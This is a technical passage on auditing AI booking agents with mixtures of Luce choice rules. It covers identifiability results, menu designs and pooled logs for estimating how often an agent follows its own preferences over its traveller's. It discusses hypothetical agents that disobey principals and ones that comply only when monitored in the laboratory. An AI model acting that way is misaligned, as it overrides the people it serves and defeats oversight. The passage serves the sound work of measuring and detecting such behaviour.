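In each of the last three columns, the top two values have the same sum as the bottom two. At κ = 2, the Station's weight under u, the values are in the proportions 12, 9, 11 and 10, which are the menus' total weights under v when v's weights are written as 5, 4, 2 and 1. At κ = 4/5, the proportions are 12, 3, 7 and 8, which are the totals under u. At 263/196, some values are positive and others negative, which is impossible for total weights, so in this example the signs alone are enough to rule out the spurious root.

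Suleymanov uses a more general check, based on α. If the Station's two weights are 2 and 4/5, the Harbour's probability on the menu with just these two hotels must be

7/18 = α × 1/3 + (1 − α) × 5/9,

so α is 3/4. Exchanging the two weights gives 1/4 instead. Each possible pair of roots implies a compliance in this way, and the true compliance must be the same for every hotel.

| Hotel | Pair of roots | Implied α |
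|---|---|---|
| Station | 2 and 4/5 | 3/4 or 1/4 |
| Station | 2 and 263/196 | 0.41 or 0.59 |
| Station | 4/5 and 263/196 | Impossible (−0.30 or 1.30) |
| Garden | 4 and 2/5 | 3/4 or 1/4 |
| Garden | 4 and 481/244 | 0.06 or 0.94 |
| Garden | 2/5 and 481/244 | Impossible (−0.02 or 1.02) |
| Park | 5 and 1/5 | 3/4 or 1/4 |

The Park has only one pair, because its third root, 2, would mean dividing by zero in the original equation. The agent books the Park exactly twice as often as the Harbour, both from the full menu and when they are the only two hotels on it. Only a compliance of 3/4, or its mirror image, 1/4, fits the choices for all three hotels.

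With a fifth hotel, the auditor could rule out the spurious root without using α. The equation for the Station uses two other hotels, here the Garden and the Park, as z and t. Replacing one of them with the fifth one would generally change the spurious root but leave the two true weights unchanged.

### Pairing the weights across hotels

The auditor now knows that the Station's weights are 2 and 4/5, the Garden's 4 and 2/5, and the Park's 5 and 1/5, but still has to sort these values into two sets. With four hotels there are eight possible versions of u, and each additional hotel doubles that number.

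Compliance also determines which values belong together. If the Station's 2 belongs to u, then α is 3/4. Assigning the Garden's 4 to u also gives 3/4, while assigning its 2/5 to u gives 1/4, so the 4 must go with the 2. By the same reasoning, the Park's 5 must go with them. The two sets are (1, 2, 4, 5), which the agent uses for three-quarters of its choices, and (1, 4/5, 2/5, 1/5), which it uses for the rest.

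These steps used only menus that include the Harbour, so the auditor can test the answer on menus without it. For example, the model predicts that when the agent chooses between just the Station and the Garden, it books the Station with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12, which matches the agent's actual choice probability.

The pairing step fails when α is exactly one half, because assigning either the Garden's 4 or its 2/5 to u then implies a compliance of 1/2. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) gives an example with two equal mixtures, in which the Garden always has weight 1. In the first mixture, one rule gives the Harbour and the Station a weight of 4 each, and the other gives them 1/4 each. In the second, one rule gives the Harbour 4 and the Station 1/4, and the other does the reverse. Both mixtures choose each hotel in any pair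 half the time, but when all three are available, the first picks the Garden 39% of the time and the second 19%.

Larger menus can therefore resolve the pairing, and Chierichetti and colleagues prove that an equal mixture is unique up to the label swap. Their algorithm solves for three options at a time. To match the labels across sets, it finds two "anchor" options whose odds differ between the two rules and includes both in every set. The rule that favours the first anchor more strongly always gets the same label.

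Another method uses the values of R. Inserting the Station's weight under one rule into R gives the menu totals under the other rule, for any compliance strictly between 0 and 1. At κ = 2, removing the Garden from the full menu lowers R by 4/3 and removing the Park lowers it by 2/3, so the rule that doesn't give the Station a weight of 2 must give the Garden twice the weight of the Park. This links 4/5, 2/5 and 1/5 without comparing α.

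Equal shares are a more serious problem when each of the two goals is a fixed ranking with no randomness of its own, the case Manzini and Mariotti study. With unequal shares, the two rankings have different probabilities, which distinguish them on every menu where they disagree. With equal shares, different pairs of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities on every menu. For example, an agent that alternates at random between Harbour > Station > Garden > Park and Station > Harbour > Park > Garden can't be distinguished from one that alternates between Harbour > Station > Park > Garden and Station > Harbour > Garden > Park.

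### The field theorem

Suleymanov's field theorem applies to agents that fit the Luce Alignment Model with at least four options. If such an agent violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), then u, v and α are generically identified up to the label swap and the scale of the weights.

Earlier proofs were less useful in practice to an auditor who doesn't know α. *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020) assumed that α was known and reduced the problem to finding the common roots of several quartic equations. Tang noted that the mixture would still be generically identifiable with α unknown, but that it wasn't clear how to estimate α efficiently.

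In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) allowed α to be unknown and used algebraic geometry to count the solutions. The label swap guarantees at least two solutions for almost all parameter values. They proved that if there are exactly two at a single well-behaved set of values, there are exactly two almost everywhere, and then checked one numerical case with algebra software. The label swap is therefore generically the only ambiguity left, but unlike Suleymanov's cubic, this result doesn't provide a procedure for finding the weights.

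If the agent satisfies IIA, field data are much less informative. The auditor sees a single Luce rule, which is consistent with every own share from zero to one. Full alignment, full compliance and α = 0 all remain possible.

Without the principal's choices for comparison, an agent that always obeys can look exactly like one that never does. This is a problem because developers want full compliance, and auditors most need to detect full disobedience.

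### Deciding which weights are the principal's

When the agent does violate IIA, an auditor could label the two sets of weights by assuming that α is greater than one half, so that the set the agent uses more often is the principal's. This may be reasonable for an agent trained to follow instructions, but it rules out in advance the worst agents, which use their own weights at least half the time. An auditor who assumed this about the second traveller's agent would report an own share of 1/4 instead of 3/4 and mistake the agent's preferences for the traveller's.

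The assumption also works badly when α is close to one half. *Model-based Clustering* (2018) points out that an ordering constraint of this kind easily produces a unique solution, but *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) warns that ordering two components by their shares biases the other estimates when the shares are nearly equal. Suppose the true compliance is 0.52. In many samples, v will appear to have the larger share by chance, and the auditor will mislabel it as the principal's. Averaged over samples, the estimate of u will be biased towards v.

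Knowing the exact value of α would be enough, provided it isn't one half. Zhang and colleagues show that when the shares are known to be 0.7 and 0.3, there is generically only one solution. An auditor might take the value from a laboratory test, but this assumes that the agent complies just as often in the field. That assumption rules out the comparison Suleymanov proposes, which uses differences in compliance between the two settings to detect agents that behave well only when monitored. The comparison also depends heavily on the labels. If compliance was 0.95 in the laboratory and could be either 3/4 or 1/4 in the field, it fell by either 0.2 or 0.7.

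It is safer to observe one of the two choice rules directly, even briefly. The auditor already knows both sets of weights and only has to decide between them, which takes far less data than measuring ρH from scratch. Between the Harbour and the Park, a traveller with weights 1 and 5 picks the Park five times in six, compared with one time in six for a traveller with weights 5 and 1. Three independent choices of the Park would be 125 times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second.

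This assumes that the traveller's own choices follow the same u that the agent is trying to follow. If the agent has misunderstood her, her choices may match neither set. The auditor could instead look for v in the agent's choices under a default prompt, provided v is the same there.

Outside knowledge can also settle the labels. If the auditor knows that the traveller prefers the Park to the Harbour, that is enough, because the two sets of weights rank these hotels differently. Such a preference would not help if the weights were 3, 2 and 1 against 9, 4 and 1, because both sets rank every hotel the same way. Knowing one of the agent's leanings is less reliable, since the traveller may share it. Changing the principal would be more informative, since u should then change while v stays the same.

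## Which menus an auditor must offer

Eighteen hotels can form 262,125 menus of two or more, so an auditor has to choose which ones to offer. With laboratory data, two menus can be enough. If the odds between two hotels on the full menu differ from their odds as a pair, the auditor can compute α from these two menus with the Δ/Φ formula, and then u and v for every hotel from the full menu. Field data require many more menus, and some collections of menus are not enough however many hotels they cover. The label swap also remains unless the auditor knows α and it isn't one half, so "identified" in this section means identified up to that swap.

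### Menus of two

If an agent follows a single Luce rule, an auditor can find all its weights by offering one hotel against each of the others in turn. For n hotels, this takes n − 1 menus.

An auditor learns much less about a mixture from pairs. The first traveller's agent, for example, has u = (3, 2, 1), v = (1, 2, 3) and α = 1/2. Its odds are 7 to 8 between the Harbour and the Station, 8 to 7 between the Station and the Garden, and even between the Harbour and the Garden. A single Luce rule with weights 7, 8 and 7 gives the same odds. An auditor who offered only pairs could not detect the second rule, and the choices would be consistent with any own share from zero to one. The full menu distinguishes the two, because the agent books the Station 33% of the time and the single rule would book it 36%.

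Adding hotels doesn't always solve this problem. In the example by Chierichetti and colleagues from the last section, two different mixtures, each combining two rules equally, split every pair of hotels evenly. In the first mixture, the Harbour and the Station both have weight 4 under one rule and 1/4 under the other. In the second, the Harbour has weight 4 and the Station 1/4 under one rule, and the weights are swapped under the other. The example also works with t and 1/t in place of 4 and 1/4, for any t above 1, and with any number of further hotels that have weight 1 under every rule. A single Luce rule that gives every hotel the same weight also splits every pair evenly.

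These three agents' choices differ only on larger menus. From a menu of the Garden, the Harbour and the Station, they book the Garden 35%, 29% and 33% of the time if t is 2. If t is 1.1, the three figures are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, even though the agents differ considerably in their conflicts. The first has one set of weights that favours both the Harbour and the Station and another that disfavours both. The second has two sets that disagree about which of these two hotels is better, and the third has no conflict.

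Choices from pairs can sometimes show that an agent is using more than one rule. Under a single Luce rule, the odds between the Harbour and the Garden equal the odds between the Harbour and the Station multiplied by the odds between the Station and the Garden. This doesn't hold for the agent in the four-hotel example, with u = (1, 2, 4, 5), v = (5, 4, 2, 1) and α = 3/4. Its odds are 7 to 11 between the Harbour and the Station and 5 to 7 between the Station and the Garden, which multiply to 0.455, but its odds between the Harbour and the Garden are 0.489. The auditor still can't find the weights from pairs alone, because four hotels give only six pairs, with one number each, and the model has seven unknowns (three relative weights in u, three in v, and α).

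### Adding menus of three

If the auditor knows that α is one half, pairs and triples together are enough to identify the weights, as Chierichetti and colleagues proved.

Their proof works with three options at a time. If each rule's weights on the three hotels are scaled to add up to one, the probability of booking a hotel from the full menu is the average of its two weights, so any guess at u gives v. The hardest case is when no hotel has the same weight under both rules. The equations for the pairs then make two of the weights in u decreasing functions of each other. A second solution would therefore have to raise one and lower the other, and the researchers show that this leads to a contradiction.

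This theorem assumes that the own share is one half, so it is of limited use for measuring that share. Chierichetti and colleagues give a second counterexample for unequal mixtures, shown as agents A and B in the table below. Every hotel except the Harbour has weight 1 under both rules. Agents C and D follow the same pattern, with different own shares and only positive weights. The last three rows give the probability that the agent books the Harbour.

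| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance α | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 28/45 |
| Harbour's weight under u | 4/9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Harbour's weight under v | 64 | 0 | 1/4 | 16 |
| Harbour and one other hotel | 8/15 | 8/15 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Harbour and two others | 4/9 | 4/9 | 44/81 | 44/81 |
| Harbour and three others | 840/2077 (40.4%) | 8/21 (38.1%) | 6/13 (46.2%) | 9/19 (47.4%) |

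For example, agent A books the Harbour from a pair with probability 2/3 × 4/13 + 1/3 × 64/65 = 8/15, and agent B does so with probability 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 0 = 8/15. When the Harbour is not on the menu, all four agents are equally likely to choose each option.

Agents A and B have the same own share, but they fail their travellers in opposite ways. Agent A's traveller likes the Harbour less than any other hotel, and the agent's own rule books it almost every time. Agent B's traveller likes the Harbour best, and the agent's own rule never books it. (A Luce rule doesn't allow a weight of zero, but a very small positive weight would serve the same purpose after small changes to the others.)

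Menus of two and three hotels can't separate agents C and D, however often the auditor repeats them, so the auditor can't even determine the own share. That share is 22% for agent C, whose own rule avoids a hotel that the traveller likes, and 38% for agent D, whose own rule strongly favours a hotel that the traveller values no more than the rest.

### Adding menus of four

In these examples, the other hotels are interchangeable, so all menus of the same size that include the Harbour give the same number. The three unknowns are the Harbour's weight under u, its weight under v, and α. Menus of two and three hotels give only two equations, so the auditor needs a third menu size.

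Three menu sizes are also sufficient. Zhao and Xia (2019) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that if there are at least four options, menus of two, three and four identify every mixture of two different Luce rules, even when α is unknown. (Plackett-Luce is the usual name for the ranking version of the Luce rule.) They also proved that smaller collections, such as all menus of up to three options or all pairs together with the full menu, leave some mixtures unidentified.

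The proof first turns choices into partial rankings. In a random utility model, the Station is the best of the Station, the Garden and the Park if it is the best of all four hotels, or if it comes second to the Harbour. An auditor therefore doesn't have to ask the agent for a ranking to calculate the probability that it ranks the Harbour first and the Station second. This is the probability that the agent books the Station when the Harbour is missing, minus the probability that it books the Station from the full menu. For the agent in the four-hotel example, this is 27.9% − 20.8% = 7.1%.

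Now suppose that a second mixture, with weights u′ and v′ and compliance α′, gave the same probabilities as the first. Subtracting one mixture from the other would give

αρ(u) + (1 − α)ρ(v) − α′ρ(u′) − (1 − α′)ρ(v′) = 0

on every menu, where ρ(u) is the Luce rule with weights u. Zhao and Xia show that no four different Luce rules can cancel out in this way on menus of two, three and four. On menus of two and three they can. Agents A and B, for instance, use rules that give the Harbour weights of 4/9, 64, 4 and 0, and these cancel when multiplied by 2/3, 1/3, −2/3 and −1/3.

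Zhao and Xia's result strengthens Suleymanov's field theorem, whose cubic uses menus of the same three sizes but identifies the parameters only generically. The remaining exceptions are agents with α = 0, α = 1 or u proportional to v, all of which satisfy IIA. A year later, Tang conjectured from numerical experiments that every mixture with a known α is identifiable once there are four options, which Zhao and Xia had already proved without assuming that α is known.

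### Counting equations

An auditor who is willing to accept some exceptions can use fewer menu sizes. A rough guide is to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns. A menu of k options gives k − 1 independent equations, because its choice probabilities add up to one. With n options overall, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 relative weights in u, n − 1 in v, and α.

| Options | Unknowns | Equations from pairs | Equations from triples | Equations from menus of four |
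|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 40 | 45 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that, when α is unknown, pairs alone identify almost every mixture if there are at least five options, and triples alone do so if there are at least four. These are also the smallest numbers of options at which pairs and triples, respectively, provide more equations than unknowns.

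For pairs, they used algebra software only for the case of five options and then added further options one at a time. Suppose the auditor already knows α and the weights of five hotels, and wants to add a sixth with unknown weights X under u and Y under v. If hotel i has weights u(i) and v(i), the agent picks it over the new one with probability

η(i) = α · u(i)/(u(i) + X) + (1 − α) · v(i)/(v(i) + Y).

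Multiplying out the denominators gives an equation that is linear in X, Y and the product XY. Three such pairs are generally enough to find the new hotel's weights, so the auditor doesn't have to offer the new hotel against every other hotel.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution. With three hotels there are five equations and five unknowns, but agents C and D would satisfy the same five equations. Tang gives an example with five equations and only four unknowns. The auditor knows that α is 1/3 and wants to find the Harbour's and the Station's shares of the total weight under each rule. The auditor sees how often the agent books these two hotels from the full menu, from the full menu with either one missing, and from the pair. If each hotel has 2/5 of the total weight under u and 3/10 under v, the equations have a second solution, in which each has 5/19 under u and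 7/19 under v. Both hotels have more weight under the traveller's rule than under the agent's own in the first solution, and less in the second. The equation from the pair doesn't help, because the two hotels have equal weight under both rules.

Tang proved that such failures are rare when α is known and the auditor offers every menu. With three or more options, different weights can give the same choice probabilities only if they satisfy a certain polynomial equation whose solutions have measure zero. If there were only three hotels, agents A and B would be one of these exceptions.

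| Menus offered | Options | Known in advance | Mixtures identified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Five or more | Nothing | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |
| Three | Four or more | Nothing | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |
| Two and three | Three or more | α = 1/2 | All | Chierichetti and colleagues |
| All | Three or more | The value of α | Almost all | Tang |
| Two, three and four | Four or more | Nothing | All with two different rules and 0 < α < 1 | Zhao and Xia |

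### When the exceptions matter

The generic results are consistent with the counterexamples. With five hotels, the possible values of u, v and α form a nine-dimensional space. The first counterexample by Chierichetti and colleagues needs α to be exactly one half, the Harbour and the Station to have weights of exactly t and 1/t, and the other three hotels to be tied. Only t can vary, so these mixtures form a curve, which has measure zero there. Zhang and colleagues call such parameters "pathological special cases" that one might assume do not occur in practice.

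That assumption is less safe in an audit, because the auditor chooses the options. An auditor testing whether an agent favours a particular hotel might naturally offer it alongside several interchangeable ones, which recreates the situation of agents C and D. Even with a hundred such hotels, pairs alone would give one equation for three unknowns, and triples would add only one more equation.

The auditor can avoid this problem by varying the price and quality of the other hotels, so that neither rule ranks them equally, or by adding menus of four hotels. Adding menus is safer because the auditor doesn't have to guess which differences the agent and the traveller care about.

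### Anchors and the number of menus

None of these results requires the auditor to offer every menu of a given size. Chierichetti and colleagues calculated how many menus are necessary, assuming that each one gives exact choice probabilities. If the menus have a fixed maximum size, the number is proportional to n when the auditor can use earlier results to choose each new menu, and to n² when the auditor has to fix the whole list in advance.

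The difference comes from pairs of options that the auditor never offers together. Suppose α is one half and every hotel has weight 1 under both rules unless stated otherwise. In one mixture, the first rule gives both the Harbour and the Station weight 2. In the other, the first rule gives only the Harbour weight 2, and the second gives only the Station weight 2. Menus that contain only one of these two hotels show that one of the rules favours it, but not whether the same rule favours both hotels.

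Only a menu with both hotels can separate these mixtures, but a menu with just those two isn't enough, because the agent books each one half the time in both mixtures. If the menu also includes the Garden, the agent books the Garden 26.7% of the time in the first mixture and 25% in the second. An auditor who doesn't know which two hotels are unusual has to include every pair of hotels in some menu, and the number of pairs grows with n².

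A plan that includes the same two hotels in every triple avoids this only if those two are anchors, meaning that the odds between them differ under the two rules. In the example above, the Garden and the Park are tied under both rules, so they can't be used to tell which rule is which. If the Harbour and the Garden are the anchors, the triple with the Station shows whether the rule that favours the Harbour also favours the Station.

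To find the anchors, Chierichetti and colleagues first offer triples that all contain one particular hotel and together cover all the others, along with the three pairs in each triple. Once they have two anchors, they put each remaining hotel in a triple with both of them. This takes about 6n menus for n hotels, or at most 100 for 18 hotels. If the auditor has to choose the menus in advance, any two hotels might turn out to be the anchors, so the list has to include every pair of hotels, plus every triple that contains one chosen hotel. For 18 hotels, that is 289 menus.

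For unequal mixtures, a list fixed in advance can be much shorter. Zhao and Xia divide the options into groups of four that share one option, and offer all 11 menus of two or more options from each group. The shared option puts the weights from different groups on the same scale, and α shows which rule is which, as it did for single hotels in the last section. Six groups cover 18 hotels, so the auditor needs at most 66 menus. But this relies on telling α from 1 − α, which is hard in practice when α is close to one half.

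Tang needs only about 3n menus when α is known, but nearly all of them contain every option or all but one. Such menus may be closer to what an agent sees on a real booking site, which usually lists everything available and drops a hotel when it sells out. They are less convenient for an auditor who can design the menus, because each option is chosen less often from a long list, and the sample sizes that Tang derives grow quickly with the number of options.

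### A menu plan

An auditor who doesn't know α can combine anchors with groups of four. For 18 hotels, the first stage uses nine triples that all include the Harbour and together cover the other 17 hotels, plus the pairs within each triple. One of the 17 has to appear in two triples, so this takes 35 different menus. If the odds between two hotels differ between the triple and the pair, those two can serve as anchors. If the odds are the same in every triple and its pairs, either every hotel has the same ratio of u to v as the Harbour, or α is 0 or 1. The agent then satisfies IIA, and the auditor could not learn the own share from more menus of any size.

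In the second stage, the auditor divides the other 16 hotels into eight pairs, adds both anchors to each pair, and offers every menu within each group of four. This takes 81 menus, because the pair of anchors appears in all eight groups but has to be offered only once. The first stage may already have covered some of these menus. The menus of four rule out confusions like the one between agents C and D, and the anchors keep the labels consistent even if α is exactly one half. One anchor also puts the weights from all the groups on the same scale.

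These 81 menus give 129 independent probabilities for 35 unknowns, so the auditor can also test whether the choice model fits. The agent's compliance might change as the menu grows, so the auditor should add a sample of larger menus and check whether the estimated u, v and α predict the agent's choices from them. Two language models may need different anchors, since two hotels on which one model's rules disagree may be tied under the other's.

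A much larger plan is feasible with language models. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, had GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among 18 Apple Watches. The researchers offered all pairs, all triples and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 menus in all. Each model chose 2,000 times from every menu, which is about 17.6 million choices per model. The researchers shuffled the order of the watches each time so that a preference for certain positions would not distort the results.

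With 2,000 choices per menu, the second stage of the smaller plan would need 162,000 choices. But the larger collection let Chang and colleagues test the much more general hypothesis that some random utility model could explain the choices. The test rejected this hypothesis for both AI models. Every mixture of Luce rules is a random utility model, so no values of u, v and α could have described either AI model's choices across all these menus.

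## Many principals and more than two sets of preferences

The results so far concern an agent that serves one traveller. A booking company's log usually covers thousands of travellers, and it may not show whom each booking was for. Suppose half of these travellers have weights u = (1, 2/3, 1/3) on the Harbour, the Station and the Garden, the other half have weights v = (1, 2, 3), and the agent always obeys the traveller it is booking for. From the full menu, travellers with weights u get the Harbour half the time and those with weights v get it a sixth of the time, so the Harbour makes up a third of these bookings in the pooled log. Its share was also a third in the first hotel example, where a single traveller with weights u had an agent that followed v half the time. The two logs agree on every other menu too.

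An auditor who applied the Luce Alignment Model to the pooled log would therefore report an own share of one half, even though the agent never disobeyed anyone. All the situations in this table produce the same log.

| Travellers | What the agent does | Own share |
|---|---|---|
| All have weights u | Follows v half the time | 1/2 |
| 70% have u, 30% have v | Follows v in two choices out of seven, otherwise obeys | 2/7 |
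| Half have u, half have v | Obeys everyone | 0 |
| Half have u, half have v | Gives each group what the other group wants | 1 |

The travellers' own choices don't help the auditor if the auditor pools them too. In the last two rows, the travellers' pooled record is identical to the agent's, although one agent obeys everyone and the other obeys no one. Because the travellers' pooled record also violates IIA, the Δ/Φ formula gives α = 1/2 in both cases.

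Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on the judgements of many annotators, who each say which of two responses is better. Suppose the annotators split evenly. They may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or they may all be indifferent but forced to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices reveal only the average leaning and can't separate these explanations. Asking the same annotator twice would reveal a lasting split, and letting annotators abstain would reveal indifference.

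Comparing the agent with the average traveller may not solve the auditor's problem, because pooled choices can give the wrong average. Suppose 70% of travellers prefer the Harbour to the Station at odds of 3 to 1, and the other 30% prefer the Station at odds of 27 to 1. The Harbour wins 54% of the pooled choices. But if utility is the logarithm of an option's weight, as is usual in logit models, the Station has the higher average utility, because the minority's preference is three times as strong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that nobody can learn the average from anonymous preferences.

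Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ here is the smallest difference in average utility that the analyst wants to detect. Even so, existing data may not be enough. A dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three each on average.

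### Three or more components

If a company serves two groups of travellers and its agent also has preferences of its own, the pooled log is a mixture of three Luce rules. A mixture of k rules over n hotels has kn − 1 unknowns, made up of n − 1 relative weights for each rule and k − 1 shares. Four hotels give 17 independent choice probabilities across all their menus, which is more than the 11 unknowns of a three-rule mixture but fewer than the 19 of a five-rule mixture.

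Even if the auditor finds every component, the own share depends on which of them belong to the agent. Suppose three components account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the choices. If exactly one is the agent's, the own share is one of these three numbers. If the agent could have several sets of preferences, or none, the own share could also be 0%, 70%, 80% or 100%. With two components, the label swap left only two possible values.

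Observing some of the travellers' own choices would help assign the components. But if some travellers share the agent's preferences, their choices and the agent's disobedience form a single component. This happens in the second row of the table above, where half of all choices follow v but only two in seven come from the agent. More data of the same kind would not show how to divide that component correctly.

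*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) examines how many hotels an auditor needs in order to find the components. The paper assumes that each observation is a full ranking of the options, as in some elections, which is much more informative than a single booking. Even with full rankings, some mixtures of k rules are unidentifiable when there are 2k − 1 options or fewer.

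The failures they construct resemble agents C and D from the last section, because every rule ties all the options except one. Only that option's position in a ranking is then informative. With 2k − 1 options, its position gives 2k − 2 independent probabilities, one fewer than the number of unknowns. The 2k − 1 unknowns are the option's weight under each of the k rules and k − 1 shares.

These failures also occur when an auditor sees only bookings, because two mixtures that rank the options in the same way also choose in the same way from every menu. Positive results for rankings don't carry over so easily, because bookings contain less information.

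Zhao and colleagues proved that full rankings identify every mixture of two rules once there are four options. For larger mixtures, their guarantee is generic and requires at least six options. With m options, the number of rules can be at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, which rises from 2 with six options to 6 with eight and 24 with ten.

Zhao and Xia later extended the analysis to partial rankings and to choices from menus. If no menu has more than 2k − 1 options, some mixtures of k rules cannot be identified, however many options there are overall.

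| Components | Some mixtures fail with this many options or fewer | To rule out every failure, menus must reach at least | Full rankings identify almost all mixtures with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 options | 4 options (all mixtures) |
| 3 | 5 | 6 options | 8 options |
| 4 | 7 | 8 options | 8 options |
| 6 | 11 | 12 options | 8 options |

So menus of two, three and four hotels, which were enough for one traveller and one agent, are not always enough once there is a second group of travellers. An auditor could ask the agent for rankings instead. Zhao and Xia show that if full rankings of eight options identify a mixture, then ordered lists of the agent's top three, combined with rankings of five options at a time, also identify it. But a language model might use different criteria to rank hotels than to book one, so the auditor would have to check that the rankings predict the bookings.

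Researchers sometimes interpret components without checking that they are unique. Gormley and Murphy (2008) fitted four Plackett-Luce components to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and treated each component as a bloc of voters. Zhao and colleagues point out that four components need at least eight options to rule out non-unique components, and that five options are too few even for their generic result. A different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. An auditor who fits four components to bookings from five hotels and decides that one component looks like the agent could face the same problem.

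### Tastes that vary continuously

Travellers may not fall into a few groups. Economists often describe each option by features such as price and location, and assume that a chooser's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights, called coefficients, vary from person to person. If each person also follows a Luce rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, the result is a random-coefficients logit, in which the unknown is a whole distribution of coefficients.

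Choices from pairs can't identify this distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose half of a population has coefficients β and the other half has the opposite preferences, −β. If someone with β picks one option from a pair 80% of the time, someone with −β picks it 20% of the time, so the population as a whole picks it 50% of the time. The population splits evenly like this on every pair, just as it would if everyone chose at random.

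In terms of weights, β and −β correspond to u and 1/u, which is Suleymanov's adversarial case. Choices from pairs can mislead even when the shares are unequal. An agent that follows its principal 60% of the time and adversarial weights 40% of the time makes the same choices from pairs as one that follows its principal 20% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The own share is 40% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

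Zhang and colleagues' result on pairs has rare exceptions, including mixtures of exact opposites. In a continuous distribution such as a bell curve, every taste has its opposite somewhere in the population, so this exception becomes typical.

One more option is enough to reveal the difference. Suppose three hotels are identical except that the Harbour is one unit more central. Half of all travellers like a central location (a coefficient of 1), and the other half dislike it equally (a coefficient of −1). The two halves choose the Harbour 57.6% and 15.5% of the time, respectively. The average is 36.6%, compared with 33.3% if nobody cared about location.

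More generally, the auditor can start from a menu of identical hotels and gradually change one feature of one hotel. The slope of that hotel's choice probability gives the average coefficient, and the curvature gives the average squared coefficient. Together they show how widely tastes vary. With three hotels, the curvature at the starting point is 2/27 times the average squared coefficient. With two hotels, the curvature there is zero, so the auditor can't use it to measure the spread of tastes.

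In 2012, Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari proved that, under fairly mild conditions, choice data identify the whole distribution of preferences in a random-coefficients logit. Chidambaram and colleagues apply this result to annotators and conclude that developers could learn how preferences vary by asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses, even if each one answers only once.

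The theorem requires the features to vary continuously, but a small range is enough. An auditor who repeatedly offers the same few hotels at fixed prices sees only a finite number of choice probabilities, which can't determine an arbitrary continuous distribution. Redrawing the prices, as Kireyev did, would be much more informative.

The distribution of tastes also has to be the same on every menu. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this reasonable for annotators, because developers assign prompts at random. It is much less reasonable for a booking log, because travellers who care about price search for cheap hotels, and the menus in the log therefore depend on the tastes of the people who saw them. An auditor who ignored this might mistake a change in customers for a change in the agent's behaviour.

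Suppose the auditor recovers the distribution. If travellers' tastes vary smoothly but the agent has one fixed set of preferences, the agent's choices will appear as a spike, and the size of the spike is the own share. The auditor could then find the agent without knowing any traveller's identity. But a large group of travellers with identical tastes would also produce a spike, and an agent whose own preferences varied with the wording of the prompt might not produce one.

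### Mixtures that fit too much

The restriction to weighted sums of known features matters because a mixed logit without it can approximate every random utility model, as McFadden and Train showed. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the random coefficients logit, which has this restriction, from the mixed logit, which allows any utilities.

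A Luce rule with very unequal weights behaves almost like a fixed ranking. With weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, an agent picks the best available hotel about 99% of the time or more on every menu, and more extreme weights can bring this as close to 100% as desired. Three hotels have six possible rankings, so an auditor can imitate any random utility model by mixing six such rules, one for each ranking, in freely chosen shares.

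A good fit from such a mixture shows only that some random utility model fits the data. It doesn't show that the components are real or which of them belong to the agent. When the components are fixed rankings, more than one set of rankings may fit the same data, as *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) shows for certain pairs.

A random-coefficients logit is easier to refute. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that it is the only kind of choice rule with three properties. First, an option that is better in every respect must be at least as likely to be chosen. Second, small changes in the options must cause only small changes in the choice probabilities. Third, combining separate decisions must not change the choice probabilities within each one. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel as a package, and the costs and travel times add up, it must choose each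 hotel as often as it would if it booked the hotel alone.

An auditor can test this third property directly by offering the same hotels with and without flights. If the hotel probabilities change, no distribution of coefficients on cost and time can explain the agent's choices. The model does allow the two bookings to be correlated, since a traveller who wants a cheap flight may well want a cheap hotel.

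### How differently the types must behave

All these models assume Luce rules. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, drop that assumption and ask what an analyst can learn from a single menu, knowing only which options each type of chooser might pick. Their types can be different people or different states of one person. The same equations cover both cases, which also shows why a pooled log can't distinguish a varied clientele from a divided agent.

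Suppose that travellers with dogs can stay only at the Garden, and that families can stay at the Station or the Garden because the Harbour doesn't admit children. The agent's own preferences may lead it to any of the three. Each type can then be assigned a different hotel that it might choose, with the Garden for dog owners, the Station for families and the Harbour for the agent. Kops and colleagues prove that the shares of the types are generically identified if and only if such an assignment exists. If there is exactly one, as here, the shares are identified without exception.

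This means that only one set of shares fits once each type's choice probabilities are given, but the auditor must know those probabilities to calculate the shares. If 10% of all bookings are at the Harbour, they must all come from the agent's own preferences, because no obedient agent would book that hotel. The own share is 20% if those preferences lead to the Harbour half the time and 40% if they lead there a quarter of the time. An auditor who doesn't know how often they lead there can still conclude from this one menu that the own share is at least 10%.

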